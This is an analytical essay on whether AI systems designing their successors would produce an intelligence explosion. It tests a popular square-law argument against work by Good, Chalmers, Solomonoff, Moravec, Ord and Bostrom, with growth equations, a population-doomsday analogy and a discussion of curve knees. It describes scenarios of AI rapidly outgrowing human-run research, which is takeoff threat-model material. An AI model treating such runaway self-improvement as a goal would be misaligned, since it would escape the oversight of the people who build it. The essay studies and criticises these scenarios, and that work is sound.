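# The argument that AI-designed AI leads to runaway growth after a knee point

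## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. They do this by contributing to AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. An AI system that an earlier one designed, or helped to design, is the earlier system's successor, and one round of the process is a generation. The process forms a feedback loop because the better AI system built in one generation is a better researcher in the next. Since the 1950s, some writers have argued that this loop would at some point lead to a period of very fast growth in AI capability, usually called an intelligence explosion.

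"Recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" are both broader terms than they sound. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the first for everything from cases where people still do almost all of the work to cases where they do none of it, including loops whose gains soon stop. An intelligence explosion is a stronger outcome, though it need not mean growth to infinity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that produces years of advances in months or less.

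### The popular argument, step by step

The idea also has a popular version with a formula in it. An anonymous commenter in an online discussion put the central claim this way: "As AI increases, the AIs thus generated increase by a factor of AI^2." In full, the argument runs:

1. AI systems can design AI systems.
2. A better AI system designs a better successor.
3. The quality of the successor rises with the square of the designer's capability, so that a designer twice as capable makes a successor four times as good.
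4. At human parity, the point at which AI-designed systems are as good as human-designed ones, each model can make a better one, which can make a better one again.
5. From then on growth is exponential, and the curve turns sharply upward at a "knee".
6. Slow progress today is therefore no evidence against a steep rise later.

The commenter set human parity at 1 and justified the square only briefly, saying that once AI improves itself, its progress applies to itself. On a charitable reading, capability counts twice, as the thing being improved and as the skill of whoever is improving it. That is a reason to expect some feedback, but not much reason to expect an exponent of exactly 2. Squaring also does not produce exponential growth in the strict sense, which has a constant doubling time.

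### How developers make an AI model

The core of a present-day AI system is a model, a neural network made up of a very large collection of numbers (the weights) that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers do not write the weights by hand. They write a training program, feed it data, and let thousands of processors adjust the weights in small steps until the outputs improve by some chosen measure. An AI that designs another AI would therefore design this training process rather than write the new system line by line, and most of the work of producing the model would still be computation.

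The main ingredients of the recipe are algorithms, data and compute. The algorithms include the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting its weights. The data includes text, code, images and, increasingly, practice tasks that a computer can mark. Compute is the computing power used for training, experiments and running finished models. A language model usually goes through pretraining first, learning to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. In post-training, it practises narrower tasks, and the training program reinforces its better answers. Long training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so researchers first test changes to the recipe in smaller experiments. After training, engineers wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions.

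Ord lists several possible loops through which AI could improve AI: systems could devise better tools for making chips, design better chips, make pretraining cheaper, make it yield a more capable model, fine-tune their own weights, or rewrite their own harness. These loops run at very different speeds. A better training method can be used in the next experiment, but putting a better chip to use takes longer because it depends on factories and data centres. Chan and colleagues focus on software for this reason.

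*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the human side of the work between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments. The report draws on a July 2025 workshop, where AI systems appeared most useful for engineering, especially coding. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Language models also grade other models' outputs and filter training data at a scale that no human staff could match. Producing a new model also requires fundraising, hiring and buying hardware, which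 are not part of AI design.

This makes human parity less clear-cut than in the popular argument. An AI system may write experimental code faster than any engineer and still choose experiments badly. The popular argument defines parity by the end product, so an AI-run process reaches it when it yields models as good as those from a human-run one. But an AI system could pass human level in one part of the job years before another, in which case there may be no single day when the behaviour of the whole process changes.

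### The published ancestors

The idea is much older than these techniques. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his answer. He thought that automata below some critical size can only make simpler automata, so successive generations degenerate, while those above it can make automata more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive.

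Von Neumann's threshold depends on how a machine compares with the machines it produces, while human parity depends on how those machines compare with what people can build. A system might pass von Neumann's threshold without reaching human parity, since it could design AI worse than people do and still produce something slightly better than itself.

The statistician I. J. Good made the comparison with humans central to the argument. His *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) contains an early and very short version, in which people can put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. This version includes a threshold but does not specify how high it is or how large each improvement must be.

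In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton at a small further cost. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow, which he defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", but he did not specify a growth curve. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though the odds were against it, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

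The most widely cited version of the argument is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. His prediction that someone would probably build one within the twentieth century did not come true, but the argument does not depend on the date.

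The argument depends on a step that Good left implicit and that Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*, a long philosophical analysis. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one better than any that people can design. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the next machine. Human level matters here only because people were the previous designers.

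Good's argument has a gap, at least when applied to present-day AI. He compared his machine with any single person, but the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and a machine that outdoes each of them individually has not yet outdone the organisation. Running many copies of the machine could close this gap. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do AI R&D at expert level, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They add that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, so a workforce a million times larger should not be expected to make progress a million times faster.

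### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers divided the argument into three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will soon lead to AI above the human level, and that will soon lead to superintelligence, by which he meant AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last premise contains the feedback loop and relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

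He also gave a formal version, which does not need the word "intelligence" at all. Take any ability that one can put on a scale, and let $G(x)$ be how much of it a system $x$ has. Let $G'(x)$ be the highest value of $G$ among the systems that $x$ is able to create. The loop needs two things. People must be able to create a system with more of the ability than they have themselves. And whenever a later system $a$ in the line has more of the ability than another system $b$, its lead as a designer must be at least as large, in proportion:

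$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose the first machine beats its human makers by a ratio $\delta$. It can then create a successor that beats it by at least $\delta$, and each successor can do the same. After $n$ generations, ability has grown by a factor of at least $\delta^n$. If $\delta$ is 1.1, a gain of 10% each time, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

A fixed percentage gain, repeated, is enough to meet Chalmers's condition. A square law would more than meet it above human parity, but his argument doesn't use one, so refuting that popular formula leaves the case for an intelligence explosion roughly as strong as before.

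However, the fixed percentage is an assumption, and Chalmers thought it the most promising place for an opponent to attack. A 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, no model would be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion therefore requires not only that each model can make a better one, but also that the gains don't shrink too quickly.

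Chalmers himself suspected instead that a 10% gain in ability might well bring a gain of more than 10% at the next step. He compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was modest, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. This is the closest the older literature comes to supporting a more-than-proportional law, but it is a single analogy from human history and gives no exponent.

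How long each generation takes is a separate question. Forty-nine generations take about half a century at one a year and about four years at one a month. Chalmers recognized this and supported the word "soon" with an additional premise, that machines above human level would run on hardware much faster than the brain. The popular argument has no such premise. Its proponents infer a steeper curve from better successors without mentioning how long a successor takes to build.

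The current version of the argument does without the square too. Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI R&D, and that this workforce then produces AI systems that enlarge it further. They concede that older technologies have had similar loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But they argue that AI is different because it could take over a growing share of the whole process, so that each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next. To show that the effect could be large, they ask the reader to imagine AI companies with a tenth of their researchers, and expect that progress would slow dramatically. It probably would, but it does not follow that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up by as much, and the square law is supposed to give the size of that speedup.

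### Which steps are facts, which are mathematics and which are definitions

*Against the singularity hypothesis* divides claims of this kind into three components: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity is the least developed part of the popular argument, which squares "AI" without defining how to measure it.

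The argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers pointed out that if his argument succeeds on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The claim that quality rises with the square of capability has the same problem, since squaring a capability only doubles its score on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale is a matter of definition, and the claim is neither true nor false until someone makes that choice. The exponent then becomes an empirical question. It could be 2 or 1.3, or it could change along the way. Ord finds it remarkably unclear what the capability term in such models should stand for. Some recent models avoid the difficulty by tracking how efficiently an AI system uses compute, which is easier to measure but isn't the same as intelligence.

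The claim that AI systems can design AI systems is empirical and a matter of degree, since it depends on how much of the work they can do. The claim that a better AI system designs a better successor is true almost by definition if "better" means better at designing AI. If "better" means more intelligent, or higher-scoring on tests, the claim is empirical and could be false. Chalmers says his thesis might fail if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

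Setting human parity at 1 is a matter of definition, but the claim that every model from parity onward can make a sufficiently better one is empirical. That claim is the proportionality thesis in other words. Chalmers notes that a system well below human level could in principle start the same process, provided it could improve itself or design something better.

The shape of the curve is a mathematical question. Given a rule for the gain per generation and the time each generation takes, one can calculate whether growth is exponential, faster or slower. The last step, about slow progress today, is only partly mathematical. A curve can be nearly flat now and steep later, but whether slow progress is therefore no evidence at all depends on whether progress so far would have looked the same if no intelligence explosion were coming.

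## What growth would a square law produce?

The commenter's one-line formula fits at least three growth rules. The successor's capability $A$ could be the square of its maker's, the successor could improve on its maker by an amount proportional to that square, or capability could grow continuously, without distinct successors, at a rate proportional to its own square. These rules are easy to confuse because each contains $A^2$. None produces exponential growth, but only the first has a threshold at human parity, and only the third reaches infinity at a finite date.

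### The three rules in numbers

The most literal version is the squaring rule. Let $A_n$ be the capability of the system in generation $n$, with human parity at 1. Then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n^2$$

Under the squaring rule, a system at 1.1 makes a successor at 1.21, followed by 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1. A system at 0.9 makes one at 0.81, followed by 0.66 and 0.43, much like von Neumann's automata below the critical size. (In practice a developer would keep the 0.9 system and discard its successor, so AI would not get worse, but the loop would contribute nothing.) A system at exactly 1 makes another at 1. Parity is therefore the only level above zero at which the rule produces no change, whereas in the popular argument every model from parity onward makes a better one.

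After $n$ generations, $A_n = A_0^{2^n}$. The exponent doubles each generation, so growth above parity is double-exponential. If $A$ starts at 1.1, it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe after eleven generations, whereas with a fixed gain of 10% per generation it would reach about 3.

Under the increment rule, a successor keeps its maker's capability and adds something proportional to the square:

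$$A_{n+1} = A_n + kA_n^2$$

With $k = 0.1$, a system with a capability of 1 makes one at 1.1, and the next three generations are at 1.22, 1.37 and 1.56. The percentage gain is $k$ times the current capability, so it is 10% at a capability of 1, 20% at 2 and 100% at 10. Growth looks slow for the first ten generations, with $A$ reaching only 6.1. $A$ then reaches about 20 in the twelfth generation, 400 in the fourteenth and 26 million in the sixteenth. Once $A$ is well above 10, the squared term dominates and each system's capability is roughly a tenth of the square of its maker's, so this growth is double-exponential too. But it doesn't depend on parity, since a system at 0.5 also makes a better one, with a gain of 5%.

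The growth equation does away with generations:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2, \qquad A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1 - kA_0t}$$

If $A$ starts at 1 and $k = 0.1$ a year, capability reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5 and 8 at year 8.75. Each doubling of $A$ doubles the percentage growth rate, which halves the time to the next doubling. This is hyperbolic growth, and its singularity is at year 10, when the denominator of the solution reaches zero and $A$ becomes infinite. Nothing special happens at parity here either. Starting at $A = 0.5$ moves the singularity to year 20.

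The table compares the rules with a fixed gain of 10% a year, assuming one generation a year. The squaring rule has to start above 1 to produce growth.

| Year | Fixed 10% gain, from 1 | Squaring rule, from 1.1 | Increment rule, from 1 | Growth equation, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 21 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 4.3 | 10 |
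| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 × 10⁴² | 6.1 | infinite |
| 12 | 3.1 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶⁹ | 20 | none |
| 15 | 4.2 | 2 × 10¹³⁵⁶ | 16,000 | none |

Only the fixed gain produces exponential growth. The commenter called the square law exponential, and also described exponential functions as growing like $ax^n$, which is a power function. In a power function the variable is the base, while in an exponential function such as $n^x$ it is the exponent. If $x$ counts years, $x^2$ grows by 21% between year 10 and year 11 and by only 2% between year 100 and year 101, but $2^x$ doubles every year. Capability that rose as the square of time would therefore grow by a smaller percentage each year. The popular argument squares capability rather than time, and a square inside a feedback loop produces growth much faster than exponential, so the commenter's word understates the claim.

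### What depends on the unit and the scale

The squaring rule has its threshold at 1 because $1^2 = 1$, which has nothing to do with AI. Doubling the scale puts human parity at 2 but leaves the threshold at 1, which is now half of human parity. A system that was at 0.9, where repeated squaring made it shrink, is now at 1.8, and squaring takes it to 3.24 and then to 10.5, although the system itself hasn't changed. If parity is 100, as on a percentage scale, every system above a hundredth of human capability grows without limit.

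A rule about real systems cannot depend on units in this way, so the squaring rule needs a constant:

$$A_{n+1} = cA_n^2$$

The threshold is then at $1/c$. If human parity is 1, $c$ is the capability of the successor that a system at parity would make. With $c = 2$, the takeoff starts at half of human parity, and with $c = 0.5$, it starts at twice human parity. Finding the threshold would require measuring $c$. The popular argument has $c = 1$ only because the commenter left the constant out, and without that value it gives no reason to expect anything special at parity. The increment rule and the growth equation avoid this problem because they already contain a constant $k$. A change of unit changes $k$ but not the growth they predict.

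Changing the scale causes a bigger problem than changing the unit. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so on a logarithmic scale the squaring rule doubles a system's distance above parity every generation. For the line that starts at 1.1, the distances are roughly 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 3. This is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Two people using different scales could therefore disagree about whether the same sequence of AI systems showed exponential or double-exponential progress without either being wrong.

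Ord uses the real example of chess programs to show how much confusion the choice of scale can cause. The usual measure of chess skill, the Elo rating, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady pace, which looks linear. But a steady gain multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, so their progress is equally well described as exponential. Most measures of AI capability have the same ambiguity.

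If a quantity reaches a singularity, meaning that it passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too. Ord concludes that the choice of measure often affects whether growth is super-exponential, but has much less effect on whether growth reaches a singularity.

The exception is a measure with a maximum. Suppose an engineer tracks how long a system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. If its reliability rises from 99% to 100%, this average goes to infinity, even though reliability has risen by only one percentage point. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that disappears under a better choice of measure. Ord warns that the METR time horizon, a popular measure of the length of tasks an AI system can complete, is somewhat like this. It could go to infinity while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

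### Why infinity requires shrinking generations

The increment rule and the growth equation use the same square law with the same constant, but after ten years the increment rule gives 6.1 and the growth equation gives infinity. They differ only in how often the gains compound. Under the increment rule, an improvement starts to help with research when the next system is ready a year later, whereas under the growth equation it helps immediately.

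Ord builds his analysis of intelligence explosions on this difference. If each trip round the feedback loop takes the same time, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite no matter how steep the rule is. If each generation added $e^A$ instead of a multiple of $A^2$, capability would soon be too large to write down, but it would still be finite at every date. The same holds if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, whether that is a month or a minute.

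A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero, and they must shrink fast enough. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$-th generation and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem is that capability has a singularity if and only if

$$\sum T_n \text{ converges} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ diverges to } +\infty$$

Infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, and their combined gains must also grow without limit. He calls the time requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many stages.

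Generation times can shrink toward zero and still fail the Zeno condition. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third, and so on. After ten years there have been more than 12,000 generations, and the latest took about 42 minutes. But the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so only finitely many generations come before any given date. With these generation times, even multiplying $A$ by $2^A$ each generation would not produce a singularity. If the times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, their sum is finite, and gains of just $1/n$ per generation are enough to produce one.

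In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, considered what would happen if AI systems did the research behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power per dollar. In Ord's simplified version, the AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year and the one after it half a year. The intervals add up to 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite. Each generation brings the same gain, a doubling, so growth runs away only because the intervals shrink, which the popular argument leaves out.

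Ord thinks it highly unlikely, for physical reasons covered later, that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects super-exponential growth without a singularity to be the default. People could easily mistake this for growth with a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising in even steps, it would follow a curve of roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is finite at every date. Many readers of the economics literature would see those first three months and conclude that the growth was hyperbolic.

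Growth can still be worryingly fast without a singularity. Under the increment rule above, with one-month generations, a starting value of 1 grows to 26 million in sixteen months. Ord notes that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve didn't change, since a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Where a square could come from

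Some published models give better reasons for an exponent of 2 than the commenter did. The halving series is a simplification, and the actual model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turns out to be a square law. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, people and AI systems together, with $c = 1$ at the start. Spending on AI researchers continues at a constant rate $R$, and each dollar buys an amount of computing power $x$, also 1 at the start. The community grows as fast as this money buys computing power, and computing power per dollar improves in proportion to the size of the community:

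$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac$$

Solomonoff set $a$ at 0.173, so that the original human community would double $x$ every four years, as it was doing at the time. Neither equation contains a square. But differentiating the left one and substituting the right one gives $c'' = a\,c\,c'$, and integrating this gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{a(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

The square appears because more AI researchers make the price of computing fall faster, and the same money then pays for more AI researchers.

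For his main case, Solomonoff assumed that a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, AI researchers equal to a tenth of the human community. His equations then reach infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the budget they take a little under 5 years, and with a tenth of the budget a little over 21, so a hundredfold difference in spending changes the time by less than a factor of five. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, so he instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100 within those 11 years. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially.

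The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at a square by another route. He had begun with a more explosive assumption, that computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, and rejected it as too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then tried something weaker. Let the power of each computer be proportional to the world's knowledge, $W$, and let the number of computers be proportional to it as well. Total computing power is then $W^2$. If computers produce new knowledge in proportion to that power and people go on adding a constant amount, then

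$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W^2 + 1, \qquad W = \tan(t)$$

The tangent goes to infinity at $t = \pi/2$. Knowledge is squared in this model because it increases both the quality and the quantity of machines, and the two multiply. If only one of them increased with knowledge, the result would be ordinary exponential growth.

This defence of the square is better than the popular argument's, and it applies fairly naturally to AI, since better AI could mean both better researchers and more copies of them. But it makes the strong assumption that both factors grow in exact proportion to knowledge. A later section addresses the empirical question of whether research returns are good enough to support an exponent as high as 2.

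Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the general case $dx/dt = x^p$, starting from $x = 1$, and found that every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. It comes at $t = 1$ with $p = 2$, at $t = 10$ with $p = 1.1$ and at $t = 100$ with $p = 1.01$. A defender of the argument can therefore replace the square with a smaller exponent above 1 and still have hyperbolic growth. The singularity would come later, though, and other limits could stop the growth first.

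There is also a narrow strip of growth laws between the exponential and the hyperbola. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity", preferred one of them, as Ord reports:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\log A$$

The factor $A$ could be the number of researchers and $\log A$ the productivity of each, if researchers benefit slightly from having more colleagues. This gives double-exponential growth without a singularity. Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the technological singularity, did not expect a mathematical one. He thought double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run technological data, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

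In continuous form, with time counted in generations, the squaring rule becomes $dA/dt = (\ln 2)\,A \ln A$. This is Kurzweil's equation, with the threshold at 1 because $\ln 1 = 0$. Read literally, then, the popular formula describes Kurzweil's milder curve, and the hyperbola appears only if the square goes into the growth equation.

However, only a narrow range of laws gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Moravec found that a growth rate of $x(1 + \log x)$ gives a double exponential, but $x(1 + \log x)^2$ gives a singularity. No measurement of AI progress is nearly precise enough to tell these laws apart. With discrete generations of fixed length, this sensitivity to the exact law disappears because growth stays finite under every rule of this kind.

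### The square law that fitted the world's population

Growth close to a square law has happened at least once, in the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Standard models of animal populations have growth slowing as crowding and competition increase, which works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. The three researchers, at the University of Illinois, supposed that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its percentage growth rate should rise with its size. They wrote this as

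$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1 + 1/k}$$

where $N$ is the number of people, and let the data determine $k$. The best fit was 0.990, which makes the exponent 2.01. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7%, over two thousand years and several technological revolutions.

A curve of this kind has a singularity, and the fit put it at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that on that date people would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They were plainly having some fun with their formula. Extended backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. But the formula was also a real success for one with so few parameters. They calculated that Charlemagne would have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence he could have had, and Napoleon to within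 30.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism. For most of history, he assumed, technology limited population: better farming fed more people, and numbers grew until income per head was back at its old level. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so twice as many people means technology improving twice as fast. Population growth then follows technological growth, and technological growth is proportional to population, which gives

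$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} \propto N, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} \propto N^2$$

Here, too, the square comes from counting the same thing twice, since people produce both children and ideas.

Kremer tested this in two ways. Over most of the past million years, the population's growth rate rose roughly in line with its size. Among regions that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and faster population growth. The second test is more persuasive because almost any two quantities that rise over history will appear related. The exponent need not be exactly 2 to produce a singularity. In a version of Kremer's model where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth is about $N^{5/3}$, which still leads to one.

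The pattern stopped in the 1960s, just after the doomsday article appeared, when the growth rate peaked at about 2.0% a year, according to Kremer's table. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, quotes the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen, whom *Popular Science* interviewed, as saying that von Foerster's picture was right just when it stopped being right.

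For decades almost nobody could have seen the departure from the curve in the total population, because the postwar surge had put the world ahead of it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the world was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the break to about 1993 and says the formula had outperformed many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. The growth rate showed the departure earlier. In the 1980s the fitted curve required growth of about 2.4% a year, but the actual figure was 1.8%. By 2020 the curve was at 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, and the United Nations projection cited in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) has it peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084.

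In a recent comment in *Science*, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall attributes the error to treating a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. He is right, and Kremer's model explains why the pattern ended. A population can only grow so fast. As technology accelerated, births could no longer keep up with it, so income per head rose instead of returning to its old level. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. The loop's acceleration therefore produced the wealth that stopped better technology from leading to faster population growth.

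Ord's theorem explains why the pattern had to end. Human generations last about 25 years and cannot shrink towards zero. To stay on the fitted curve, the population would have needed to double in about three and a half years by 2020, which is biologically impossible whatever parents want. Falling birth rates ended the pattern well before it reached that limit. Growth had begun to slow by 1970, when the curve's doubling time was still nearly 30 years.

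In the models that Ord reviews, the size of an AI research workforce is the available compute multiplied by how efficiently AI systems use it. A gain in efficiency therefore adds researchers without the delay of people being born and growing up. In effect, this restores the feedback from research progress to the number of researchers, which broke down for humans, so the models can produce hyperbolic growth again even when the supply of compute stays fixed.

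## Is there a knee in the curve, and what would cause one?

In the popular argument, AI progress is slow until it reaches a knee and steep afterwards. *Singularity is near* (2005), a blog post about Kurzweil's book of that name, quotes him as writing that exponential growth starts slowly, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blogger correctly objects that exponential curves don't have knees.

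### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no knee, because it grows by the same factor in every interval of the same length. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year grows to 2 in the first year and from 512 to 1,024 in the tenth. The first year looks flat on a chart tall enough to show the tenth, but the growth rate is 100% in both.

One can still ask where the line on the chart bends most sharply. If one unit has the same length on both axes, an exponential with growth rate $k$ has a curvature of

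$$\kappa = \frac{ku}{(1+u^2)^{3/2}}$$

at the point where its slope is $u$. The curvature is greatest at $u = 1/\sqrt{2}$, whatever the growth rate, so the sharpest bend comes where the line climbs at about 35 degrees on the page. But the angle on the page depends on how far the person drawing the chart has stretched each axis. Here is where the bend falls for the quantity that doubles every year, on three square charts:

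| Years shown | Top of the vertical axis | Sharpest bend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 100 | year 3.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 1,024 | year 6.7 |
| 0 to 20 | 1,048,576 | year 15.7 |

On the 20-year chart, the line at year 6.7 is at 0.01% of the chart's height, which looks like zero. On a logarithmic axis, the line is straight and has no bend. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, whom *Singularity is near* also quotes, pointed out that anyone who redraws such a chart five years later will see the knee five years later too. So whenever people look at an exponential curve, they will tend to think the knee was recent.

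Some readers of the post defended Kurzweil. One suggested that the knee is the point at which a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives. Another recalled the story of a lily that doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. It covers only 3% of the pond on day 25, and half of it on day 29. Both are reasonable concerns, but they depend on people's habits or the size of the pond, and the lily's doubling time is the same on day 29 as on day 5. Anyone who measured it on days 5, 6 and 7 would have found it doubling. A constant doubling time is visible from the start if the measurements are good enough, contrary to the claim by the commenter behind the popular argument that nobody can know whether growth is exponential until after the knee.

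A real knee would be a change in the growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, it would look like a bend between a shallow line and a steeper one. If the change were sudden, the bend would fall on the same date however one stretched the axes. Super-exponential growth alone isn't enough. The hyperbola from the growth equation steepens continuously, but no date before the singularity stands out. A knee requires something to raise the growth rate within a fairly short period.

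### When AI-run research overtakes people

The squaring rule has a threshold at human parity, but only because the commenter left out a constant. A better argument for a turn at parity comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, summarises it, Bostrom modelled progress as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

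Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Nick Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance could drop abruptly when an approach that is easy to improve overtakes one that is hard to improve.

The same thing could happen with AI research. Suppose that models from a human-run process get 30% better every year, while those from an AI-run process start a tenth as good but double in quality every year. A developer will use whichever process gives the better model. The AI-run process takes the lead after about 5.3 years, and progress at the frontier jumps from 30% a year to 100%. This is a real knee exactly at human parity. A knee of this kind would always turn upward, because a process must be growing faster than its rival at the moment it catches up.

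The weakness of this argument is that human-run and AI-run research are not separate processes. AI-run research gets better partly because people keep building better AI systems to run it. Once it overtakes human-run research, it has to produce those systems itself, so its earlier rate of improvement may be a poor guide to its later rate. Most projects will also combine human and AI work for years, which would make the knee less sharp.

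### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom proposed a different threshold for the start of the feedback loop. He called it the crossover, the point after which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He placed it after human level, because a system as capable as one person could still contribute little compared with the thousands of people working on it.

*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far most projects are from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees might spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, so the company saves 0.05% of that time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the company would then have reached the crossover.

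Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, turned the model into an equation. If a system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence $I$, other people contribute a constant amount $\beta$, and recalcitrance is a constant $k$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

The crossover is at $I = \beta/\alpha$, where the two contributions are equal. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ and $k = 1$, this is an intelligence of 10. A system that starts at 1 gains 1.1 points a year at first, 2 a year when it reaches the crossover six years later, and 11 a year at 100. In absolute terms, growth changes from almost linear to exponential. But the percentage growth rate falls throughout, from 110% a year at the start to 20% at the crossover, and then towards 10%. A different contribution becomes the larger one at the crossover, but the curve in this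 model doesn't change suddenly there.

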